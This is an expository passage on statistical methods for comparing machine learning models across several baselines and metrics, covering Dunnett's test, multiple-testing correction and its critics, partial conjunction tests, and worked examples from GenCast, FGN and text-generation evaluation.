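In 1955, Charles Dunnett published a test for comparing several treatments with one control. It can also compare a new model with several baselines, using the new model as the control. Every comparison uses the new model's mean score, so a lucky set of runs for that model raises all the t-statistics together. With equal numbers of runs, any two of the differences in mean score have a correlation of 0.5. Dunnett's test uses this correlation to find the value that the largest t-statistic exceeds only 5% of the time when all the models are equally good.

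For a new model and four baselines with five runs each, the pooled standard deviation has 20 degrees of freedom. A single two-sided test requires a t of 2.09. For each of the four comparisons, Bonferroni requires 2.74 and Dunnett's test requires 2.65. Dunnett's lower threshold makes real differences slightly easier to detect, and the test still controls the family-wise error rate if runs are independent, scores are normal and every model has the same variance.

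Because the new model appears in every comparison, an extra run of it helps more than an extra run of any one baseline. With k baselines, it is best to run the new model about √k times as often as each baseline, or twice as often when there are four.

The standard Dunnett's test does not cover several metrics, or models that answered the same questions, but resampling can extend the idea to both. To compare two models on eight per-item metrics, a researcher can run a permutation test that randomly swaps the models' outputs on the same item, keeping each output's eight scores together. After each round of swaps, the researcher recalculates the eight t-statistics and records the largest, ignoring signs. The value that only 5% of these maxima exceed becomes the threshold for every metric. The swaps preserve the correlations between the metrics, so the researcher does not have to estimate them.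 With large samples and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of the eight statistics, the threshold would be about 2.65, compared with 2.73 for Bonferroni. Metrics that nearly duplicate each other would bring it closer to 1.96.

### What belongs in the family

All these procedures use the number of tests, so the result can depend heavily on which tests the researcher counts. The image-steering method DTO had p-values of 0.000, 0.000, 0.005, 0.006 and 0.033 on five metrics with Stable Diffusion 1.5. If each metric is its own family, all five results are significant at the 0.05 level. If the five metrics form one family, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 and the last result is not significant, although it is still significant under Holm's procedure. If the family is all 50 comparisons in the paper, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.001 and only the first two results are significant.

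Published papers differ in which tests they group into a family for correction. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (Kim, Hwang and Park, 2026) compares ten recommender systems, some of which learn from users' dislikes as well as their likes. It applies Holm's correction separately to each column of its results table, so each family is narrow, covering one metric on one dataset. The paper's main new metric has five columns, one per dataset. The chance of at least one false rejection is at most 5% within each column but could be about 23% across all five.

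Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, grouped their tests into one family per question. They studied methods that mark which pixels an image classifier relied on. These methods follow a path from a reference image to the actual one, and some recent versions use a generative model to draw a curved path. To test whether the curve helps, Kavak and Wachinger replaced it with a straight line between the same two images. They compared the two paths for two generative models, on three datasets with two classifiers each, using up to nine metrics. This required 96 paired t-tests on the scores of individual images. They applied Holm's correction to all 96 together, which starts with a threshold of 0.00052.

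The straight line did significantly better in 43 tests and the curved path in 16, with no detected difference in the other 37. Because the correction covers all the tests for this question, there is at least a 95% chance that none of the 59 significant results is a false rejection, provided the tests are valid. This makes the curved path's 16 wins hard to attribute to chance. Six of them are on a single metric, where one of the generative models beat the straight line in every setting. The counts support Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion that curved paths offer no consistent gain, which leaves room for curved paths to help in some cases.

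They tested three more questions in the same way, two with 96 tests and one with 48, and did not correct across the four questions. The chance of at least one false rejection in the paper could be close to 20%. Correcting over all 336 tests would have brought it down to 5%, but the answer to each question would then have depended on how many other questions the paper included.

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran an even larger set of tests in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. They told language models to adopt a style, such as "friendly", and used another model to judge whether this changed the answers in other ways, such as making them less professional. Thirteen styles form 156 ordered pairs, which they tested on eight models and two kinds of conversation, for a total of 2,496 tests. They treated each combination of model and conversation type as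 a separate family of 156 tests.

| Correction within each family | Significant tests, of 2,496 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,798 |
| Holm | 1,400 |
| Bonferroni | 1,347 |

Holm's correction removed 398 significant results, but few of them are likely to have been false positives. Before correction, only 698 tests were not significant. Since a true null hypothesis gives a non-significant result 95% of the time, at most about 735 of the null hypotheses could have been true, and they would have produced about 37 false positives. By this estimate, only about 2% of the uncorrected discoveries were false, and the correction removed at least 360 real differences. Controlling the false discovery rate would have been a better choice for mapping which styles tend to affect each other.

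Cho and colleagues also used the tests to select 16 side effects, one for each family, that they then tried to prevent. A false positive here would have wasted an experiment, so stricter control makes more sense. Fourteen of the 16 were still significant after Bonferroni correction. Correction raised the p-value of another from 0.0025 to 0.39. The last was not significant even before correction, with a p-value of 0.059, once the test treated five answers to the same message as one observation. Correcting for the number of tests does not fix the error of counting dependent observations as independent. The p-value of about 10⁻⁸ for two image models trained with the same recipe would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

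### A rule based on emphasis

Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026), in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, propose that medical researchers should correct for multiple testing if and only if they put more emphasis on some results because their p-values are small. The family of tests to correct over is then the set from which the researchers picked those results.

They illustrate the rule with a company that tests three doses of a drug and gets a significant result only for the third. The three tests form a family because the company will market the third dose based on its p-value, even though it could argue that it asked three separate questions that each need only an ordinary test. If it only reported the three p-values side by side, it would not need a correction, but then it could not recommend the third dose.

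The rule works well for tables of model scores. Suppose a paper tests eight metrics and its abstract mentions only the three marked as significant. The p-values determined which metrics the abstract mentions, so all eight tests belong to the family. If the researchers named FID as the main metric before the experiment and the abstract would have reported its result whatever it was, that test needs no correction. The family also excludes tests that check whether the code works and appendix comparisons that the paper would report in the same way regardless of their outcome.

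Naming a main metric in advance is often better than any correction, because the researcher can test it at the full 0.05 level. The drawback is that a surprising success on another metric is only a lead to follow up in a new experiment. Claiming that a model wins on all or most metrics requires a different calculation, which the next section covers.

The rule is hard to apply to tables that star p-values below 0.05, because the stars are meant to emphasize some tests over others. Printing every p-value in the same type avoids this. Read strictly, the rule requires a correction in every starred table over all the cells that could have received a star.

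### The case against routine correction

The best-known objection to routine correction comes from Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*. Corrections reduce false positives but increase the number of real differences missed. Rothman argues that routine correction rests on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws that observation can reveal.

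Correcting for many tests reduces power substantially. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 0.05 level has a 53% chance after a Bonferroni correction for eight tests and a 33% chance after a correction for 40. In the earlier example with ten real differences among 40, the researcher would find eight without a correction, three or four with Bonferroni, and about five with Benjamini–Hochberg. More data can restore the lost power, and the amount needed grows slowly with the number of tests. Returning to 80% power after a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests takes 2.1 times as many observations, which is practical when the observations are prompts but may not be when they are training runs.

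Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, adds that a correction makes the meaning of a finding depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. If two papers report the same lead in FID with the same p-value of 0.01, it seems odd to call the lead significant in the paper that tests one metric but not in the paper that tests ten. Perneger also objects that the Bonferroni method concerns the hypothesis that all the null hypotheses are true at once, which researchers rarely care about. He compares the result to telling a doctor who ordered 20 laboratory tests only that some are abnormal. He recommends that researchers instead describe which tests they ran and why.

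In a reply to both in the *Journal of Modern Applied Statistical Methods*, Andrew Frane points out that the comparison with the doctor applies to a single overall test but not to Bonferroni's procedure, which tests each hypothesis separately. Its guarantee holds when only some of the null hypotheses are true. In the eight-metric example, it identifies the two metrics on which the models differ.

Rothman's argument about chance is somewhat persuasive for generative models, since two separately trained models almost certainly differ at least slightly on any metric. If no null hypothesis is exactly true, there can be no false positives in the strict sense, but a test can still declare the worse model better. When the true differences are tiny, a two-sided test at the 0.05 level does this almost 2.5% of the time. Forty such tests would produce about one such error on average, so running many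 tests remains a problem even if chance never fully explains an observed difference.

Perneger's objection is strongest for a reader who was interested in one metric from the start, because the other nine tests are irrelevant to that reader. The objection is weaker for someone who hears about the metric only because its result was marked significant. The two FID leads have the same p-value, but the researchers in the second paper had ten chances to find something to report. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule distinguishes these two cases, while always correcting or never correcting does not.

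Some critics of correction would rather give up p-values. Savitz and Olshan (1998), in *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, answered a critic, Thompson, who agreed with them that researchers should use hypothesis tests infrequently and should not base them on p-values. Unlike them, Thompson thought that a study that uses p-values anyway should correct them. Reporting estimates with confidence intervals does not avoid the issue entirely. If the models are equally good, there is still an 87% chance that at least one of 40 independent 95% intervals excludes zero, and a reader who looks only at that one will be misled.

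### How often papers correct

Two audits have counted how many machine learning studies correct for multiple tests. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* covers papers from 2019 to 2023. Of the 46 studies that used significance tests, 28 corrected for the number of tests. The audit accepted any correction method as adequate.

The median number of tests per study was 24, and one study had 704. If there are no real differences, 24 independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 71% chance of at least one false positive, and 704 tests would produce about 35 false positives on average. Such numbers are easy to reach because a typical study, as the audit describes it, compares five algorithms on ten datasets with three metrics, which makes 150 cells in the results tables.

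Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of a rare class to help train a classifier. They examined 71 experimental studies, selected mainly for their influence:

| Statistical analysis | Studies |
|---|---|
| Corrected for multiple comparisons | 27 |
| Pairwise tests only, without correction | 19 |
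| Stopped at one overall test of whether any methods differ | 3 |
| Bayesian tests | 3 |
| No test | 19 |

The 19 studies with uncorrected tests compared their new method with a median of six competitors. Six independent tests have a 26% chance of at least one false positive. The chance is somewhat lower when the tests all share the new method's scores. A single overall test avoids this problem but does not identify which methods differ.

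The share of studies in this field without any significance test fell from 64% before 2010 to 17% since 2021. Intharah and colleagues attribute the change to a 2006 guide by Janez Demšar, which gave researchers a complete procedure for comparing classifiers, and to a software package that implemented it. Reviewers then came to expect the tests.

Correcting the tests in the final table, for example with a Holm correction over six competitors, does not account for the earlier search for settings. In 35 of the 71 studies, the researchers chose the new method's settings using results on the evaluation data. One method's settings were chosen from 294 combinations, compared with two for SMOTE.

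Both audits mainly cover research on classifiers, so their percentages may not apply to papers on generative models. Some evaluations of generative models do correct for multiple tests, including those by Paul and colleagues and by Tran and colleagues.

If a paper doesn't correct for multiple comparisons, readers can do so themselves as long as it reports an exact p-value for every comparison. Applying Holm's procedure to eight p-values takes a minute by hand. Significance stars are not enough, because a star for p < 0.05 could mean 0.049 or 0.00001. The recommender DIGER has stars in four of six cells, and all four or none might survive a correction. In the SMOTE literature, 32 of the 71 studies include a table of p-values.

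## What it means to be better across metrics

A paper that calls its model "better across metrics" can mean that the model is better on at least one of m metrics, on every one of them, or on at least some number r. These claims have different null hypotheses, so they need different tests:

| Claim | Null hypothesis | The claim holds at level α if |
|---|---|---|
| Better on at least one metric | Better on none | The smallest p-value is at most α/m |
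| Better on every metric | Not better on at least one | The largest p-value is at most α |
| Better on at least r metrics | Better on fewer than r | (m − r + 1) times the rth smallest p-value is at most α |

The tests use one-sided p-values, where a small value is evidence that the new model is better, not just different. Two-sided p-values also work, with some loss of power, if the researcher first replaces the p-value with 1 on every metric where the new model does worse, so that a significant decline isn't counted as an improvement.

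### Three claims about eight metrics

The eight p-values that illustrated the correction procedures range from 0.0004 to 0.2, and we treat them here as one-sided. They support the first claim, that the new model is better on at least one metric, since the smallest p-value multiplied by eight is 0.0032. This claim is weak, because a model that improved on one metric and got worse on the other seven would also satisfy it.

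The second claim, that the new model is better on every metric, fails the test because the largest p-value, 0.2, is above 0.05. This test needs no correction for the number of metrics. If the claim is false, the new model is no better on at least one metric, and the p-value for that metric has at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or lower. The largest p-value can't be lower than that one, so its chance of being 0.05 or lower is also at most 5%. Adding metrics only makes the test harder to pass, whether or not the metrics are related.

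Requiring a significant improvement on every metric lowers power. If a new model really is better on ten metrics and each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, all ten independent tests succeed only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of test statistics, the chance is about 38%. If the tests are independent, raising the chance that all ten succeed to 80% takes about twice as much data.

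The second claim also depends on the list of metrics. Without the metric whose p-value is 0.2, the largest p-value would be 0.045 and the new model would be "better on every metric". The guarantee therefore holds only if the researchers chose the metrics before seeing the results.

Benjamini and Heller published a general method for testing the third claim in 2008. As Wang and Owen describe it in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing* (2015), the method ignores the r − 1 smallest p-values and applies an ordinary combined test to the rest. In the worst case under the null hypothesis, the new model is truly better on r − 1 metrics, which have the smallest p-values, and no better on the other m − r + 1. A Bonferroni correction over those remaining metrics keeps the error rate at or below α. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis*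 (2021) notes that the first two claims are special cases, with r = 1 and r = m.

| r | rth smallest p-value | Multiplier | p-value for "at least r metrics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 8 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 7 | 0.021 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 6 | 0.048 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 5 | 0.060 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 4 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.090 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 2 | 0.090 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.200 |

The data support "better on at least three metrics" but not "at least four". A researcher who has not fixed r in advance can test r = 1, 2, 3, ... in order, stopping at the first test that does not reject. The chance of overstating the number of metrics is then at most 5%, because an overstatement requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the sequence. The multipliers match Holm's thresholds, so Holm's procedure also finds three metrics, and it identifies which ones they are.

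In *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) recommended this method for comparing two algorithms on many datasets. They observed that researchers usually report the number of datasets with p-values below 0.05 as the number of wins. In our example that number would be seven, more than twice what the data support.

If the metrics were independent, we could use a more powerful test due to Fisher. It sums the logarithms of the m − r + 1 largest p-values and multiplies the total by −2. Under the worst case of the null hypothesis, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2(m − r + 1) degrees of freedom. For our eight p-values, the test would support "at least six metrics" (p = 0.012) but narrowly fail to support seven (p = 0.051). However, metrics that score the same outputs are rarely independent, and Dror and colleagues recommend the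 Bonferroni version when the dependence is unknown.

Sometimes researchers want to claim that a model improves one metric without harming the others. As in an equivalence test, they choose a margin, here the largest acceptable loss on each of the other metrics, and test whether the true loss is smaller. The claim requires all of these tests and the test for improvement to succeed, so again no correction for multiple testing is needed.

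### Beating every baseline

The largest-p-value rule also works for several baselines. To claim that a new model is better than each of four baselines on all ten metrics, a researcher runs all 40 tests and checks that the largest p-value is at most 0.05.

On a single metric, the same rule tests whether the new model beats the truly best baseline without having to identify that baseline, because a model that beats every baseline also beats the best one. Testing only against the highest-scoring baseline usually gives the same answer, since that baseline tends to have the largest p-value. But a slightly lower-scoring baseline can have a larger p-value if its scores are noisier or correlate less with the new model's.

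With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the steering method DTO had a largest p-value of 0.033 across its five metrics. This supports the claim that DTO beats the best baseline on all five, although its CLIPScore result does not survive a Bonferroni correction. Two baselines tie on CLIPScore, so DTO would have to beat both significantly. The paper's 50 comparisons together do not support "better on every metric", because six of the p-values are above 0.05.

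To test the claim that a model is better than every baseline on at least r of m metrics, the researcher takes the largest p-value across the baselines for each metric, then applies the formula for r to the resulting m p-values.

### Why a count of wins is weak evidence

Many papers support "better across metrics" with a count, such as a lead on nine metrics out of ten. Testing that count like coin tosses assumes that the metrics are independent. Under that assumption, if each metric had a 50% chance of favoring either model, the new model would lead on nine or more with a probability of 11/1,024, or about 0.011.

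This binomial test is invalid because the metrics are not separate tosses. They usually score the same outputs from the same trained model, and several may measure nearly the same quality. A lucky set of outputs then produces several wins at once. The table shows how often one of two equally good models would lead by luck, if every pair of metrics had the same correlation between the two models' differences:

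| Correlation | Leads on all ten metrics | Leads on at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 31% | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

If two equally good models are compared on ten metrics with a correlation of 0.5 between them, every number of wins from zero to ten is equally likely, so nine wins are no more surprising than five. Authors can also raise the count by adding metrics similar to one on which their model already leads.

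A permutation test that uses the new model's number of wins as its statistic can account for the dependence between metrics if it swaps the models' outputs along with all their scores. A small p-value would show only that the two models differ somewhere, not that each win is real or that the new model would win on metrics outside the table.

### GenCast and 1,320 weather targets

Weather forecasting provides an example with far more metrics. GenCast, a generative model from Google DeepMind, starts from the current state of the atmosphere and produces possible sequences of weather for the next 15 days. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2023) compares the model with ENS, the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Each system produces an ensemble of 50 forecasts to show the range of likely outcomes.

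The main metric was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), for which lower is better. For one place and time, it is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual value, minus half the average distance between pairs of forecasts (including each forecast paired with itself). If the actual temperature is 20 degrees, two forecasts of 18 and 22 score 2 − 1 = 1, while two forecasts of 22 score 2 − 0 = 2. The score therefore rewards an ensemble for showing its uncertainty.

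Price and colleagues calculated the CRPS for 1,320 targets, made up of 44 combinations of weather variable and height in the atmosphere, each at 30 lead times. The null hypothesis for each target was that the two systems would have the same CRPS over an unlimited number of years of weather, assuming a stable climate.

The data were forecasts from 730 start times in 2019, twelve hours apart. Successive forecasts face similar weather, so their scores are related. If neighboring score differences had a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrank by the same factor with each further step, the 730 differences would carry as much information as about 81 independent ones. An ordinary bootstrap would miss this because it draws start times individually and breaks up the sequence. Price and colleagues used a stationary block bootstrap, which draws runs of consecutive start times:

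1. For each start time, average each system's CRPS over the globe. Pair GenCast's score with that of the ENS forecast that began six hours earlier, since the two systems' start times differ.
2. Choose a start time at random and copy its pair of scores, then those of the following start times. After a random number of steps, jump to a new start time, and continue until the resampled series is as long as the original.
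3. Subtract ENS's average score from GenCast's in the resampled series.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times, and use the differences to construct a 95% confidence interval. Reject the null hypothesis if the interval excludes zero.

An automatic rule set the average block length separately for each target. The blocks have to be long enough to preserve the dependence between forecasts, but short enough for the series to contain many blocks.

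GenCast was significantly better on 97.4% of the targets, or about 1,286. The final version of the paper, *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024), gives 97.2%. It also reports that GenCast was significantly better on only 78% of targets by a second metric, the error of the ensemble's average forecast, so the share of wins depends on the metric even for the same forecasts.

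If the two systems were equally good on every target, 1,320 tests at the 0.05 level would produce 66 significant differences on average, about 33 of them in GenCast's favor. The number of tests therefore does not explain 1,286 wins.

GenCast's 1,286 wins on 1,320 targets are weaker evidence than they look because the targets are dependent. If all the targets rose and fell together, chance would give GenCast 1,320 wins in 2.5% of experiments and none in the others, an average of 33, the same as if the targets were independent. Whatever the dependence, the probability of 1,286 or more chance wins cannot exceed 33/1,286, or 2.6%, because a higher probability would push the average above 33. In the worst case, the count is about as strong as a single significant test. The evidence is actually stronger than that, since targets such as surface temperature tomorrow and high-altitude wind in two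 weeks are only loosely related. GenCast's lead was also between 10% and 30% for many targets at short lead times.

The claim "better on every target" fails under the largest-p-value rule. The claim "better on at least 1,200 targets" requires the 1,200th smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/121, or about 0.0004, and the share of p-values below 0.05 is not enough to tell whether it was. Testing "better on at least r targets" for r = 1, 2, 3 and so on would not work here, because the first step requires a p-value of at most about 0.00004, and 10,000 resamples cannot measure one that small.

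All 1,320 targets use weather from 2019. If conditions that year happened to favor GenCast, many of its scores would have improved together, and resampling blocks from one year cannot measure how much years differ. Price and colleagues also scored each system against its own best estimate of the actual weather, which is standard practice but could favor one of them.

A later comparison addresses both problems. It used forecasts for 2023 from a version of GenCast with some further training, and scored both systems against the same estimate of the weather. GenCast was better on 96.5% of the targets, by 4.7% on average.

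The tests also treat GenCast as one fixed trained model, so they do not cover variation between training runs.

### FGN against GenCast

The 2023 comparison comes from *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), which introduced FGN, the successor to GenCast. FGN varies its forecasts by feeding random numbers into its network, and it needs only one pass through the network per step, while GenCast needs many. FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets, with an average improvement of 6.5% and a maximum of 18%. Its ensemble's average forecast also had a lower error than GenCast's on every target.

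FGN's training directly minimizes CRPS, so the 99.9% partly measures success at that objective. Results on quantities outside the objective are more informative. FGN was 4.8% better on average at forecasting wind speed, which depends on getting two wind components right together. Its forecasts of cyclone tracks three days ahead were about as accurate as GenCast's at two days. It only matched GenCast on extreme heat.

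Alet and colleagues also tested smaller versions of FGN, which show how little a count of wins reveals about the size of an improvement:

| Version of FGN | Targets on which it matched or beat GenCast | Average improvement in CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| One model of GenCast's size, trained on single steps | 91% | 2.7% |
| The same, also trained on sequences of steps | 99.8% | 4.0% |
| Full version, four larger models | 99.9% | 6.5% |

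Between the last two rows, the average improvement grows by more than half, but the number of wins hardly changes. Once a model wins on almost every target, that number can barely rise, even if the model keeps improving.

The full version combines the forecasts of four models trained with different seeds, which reduces its dependence on any one training run. During development, one seed produced unstable forecasts, and the researchers replaced it. They found the problem in data from 2022, not the 2023 test data, so the replacement does not bias the test. However, the results describe training followed by a check for bad seeds, and a group that skipped the check might do worse.

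A model with a nearly perfect scorecard can still have a fault that the metrics miss. Some of FGN's humidity forecasts contain a visible honeycomb pattern left by the grid inside the network, but the pattern barely affects the CRPS for individual locations.

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that a further model built on FGN was significantly better than GenCast on 99.8% of weather targets and better than ENS on 99.2%. For cyclones, the researchers chose a different leading baseline for each metric, because none was best on all of them. Five days ahead, the new model's average error in a cyclone's position was 230 km, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ENS. But for wind strength at long lead times, the new model was worse than an average of models that US forecasters already use.

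### Combining the metrics into one score

Researchers can combine the metrics into a weighted total for each output and run one paired t-test on the totals, instead of counting wins. A single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and small leads on several metrics can add up. Suppose a new model leads by one standard error on each of ten independent, equally weighted metrics with equal spreads. None of these leads is significant on its own, but the lead in the total is √10, or 3.2, standard errors (two-sided p = 0.002). If every pair of metrics has a correlation of 0.5, the lead in the total is only 1.3 standard errors (p = 0.18).

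The winner on a weighted total can depend on the weights. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025) gives an example in which one method scores 0.8 for coherence and 0.6 for diversity, and another scores 0.7 and 0.9. With only these two metrics, the first method wins if coherence has more than three-quarters of the weight, and the second wins if it has less. A significant difference in the total therefore supports a claim only about the chosen weights. Researchers who set the weights after seeing the scores can often determine which method wins.

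Weights can also come from data. Q*Text combines coherence, diversity and perplexity into one score for generated text, and penalizes extreme values of each. Its developers tuned its nine settings to agree with human ratings. This makes the weights less arbitrary, but ties them to the raters and texts used.

### The GSD-front

Garces Arias and colleagues propose using generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) to avoid choosing weights. In GSD, one method dominates another if it is at least as good under every reasonable way of combining the metrics.

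A utility function turns an output's scores into a single value. The method allows any utility function that never falls unless at least one score falls. The function must also reflect the size of differences on metrics where size has a clear meaning. For human ratings, only the order counts, because a step from 2 to 3 may not be worth as much as a step from 4 to 5. The allowed functions include all weighted sums with positive weights and many more complicated functions.

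One method dominates another if its average utility is at least as high under every allowed utility function. The GSD-front is the set of methods that no other method strictly dominates. A method outside the front is a poor choice whatever the user's priorities, while the choice between methods on the front depends on those priorities.

To test whether a method belongs to the front, the researcher compares it with each of the others. The test statistic is the smallest difference in average utility across the allowed utility functions, and a permutation scheme provides the p-value. Every comparison has to be significant, so the largest-p-value rule applies again and no correction is needed.

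Garces Arias and colleagues applied the test to human writing and five decoding strategies, which are rules for choosing each next word from a language model's probabilities. They took 50 openings from Wikipedia and news articles. For each one, they collected the human continuation and one from each strategy, all with the same language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Two of the researchers rated the 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing their sources. Q*Text was the third metric. The averages were:

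| Source of the text | Q*Text | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 47.95 | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Top-p sampling | 32.33 | 2.70 | 2.68 |
| Top-k sampling | 35.06 | 2.46 | 2.62 |
| Temperature sampling | 38.66 | 2.24 | 2.60 |
| Contrastive search | 23.60 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Beam search | 7.02 | 1.64 | 2.36 |

All five comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level, so the researchers concluded that human writing belongs to the front, meaning that none of the five strategies dominates it. Human writing also has the highest average on all three metrics, but belonging to the front does not imply that it dominates the strategies.

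Five one-sided paired t-tests on Q*Text, a simpler method, could have supported the same conclusion if all were significant. Q*Text on its own is an allowed utility function, so a strategy with a lower average Q*Text than human writing cannot dominate human writing. The GSD test is more useful when average scores on different metrics favor different strategies, as they do for the three sampling strategies. Top-p has the best ratings and temperature sampling has the best Q*Text, so neither dominates the other in this sample.

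The method takes a lot of computation. Each comparison requires solving an optimization problem, and in the worst case, doubling the problem's size multiplies the setup work by 16. The result was also fragile. Garces Arias and colleagues calculated how many of the 50 prompts could come from an arbitrary other source without a comparison losing significance. The number was only one for four of the five comparisons and three for the fifth.

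A front also becomes less selective as the number of metrics grows. One model dominates another only if its average is at least as high on every metric. For two equally good models and ten independent metrics, the chance that one of them leads on all ten is 0.2%. With that many unrelated metrics, nearly every competitive model would be on the front, so the front would be little help in choosing among them.
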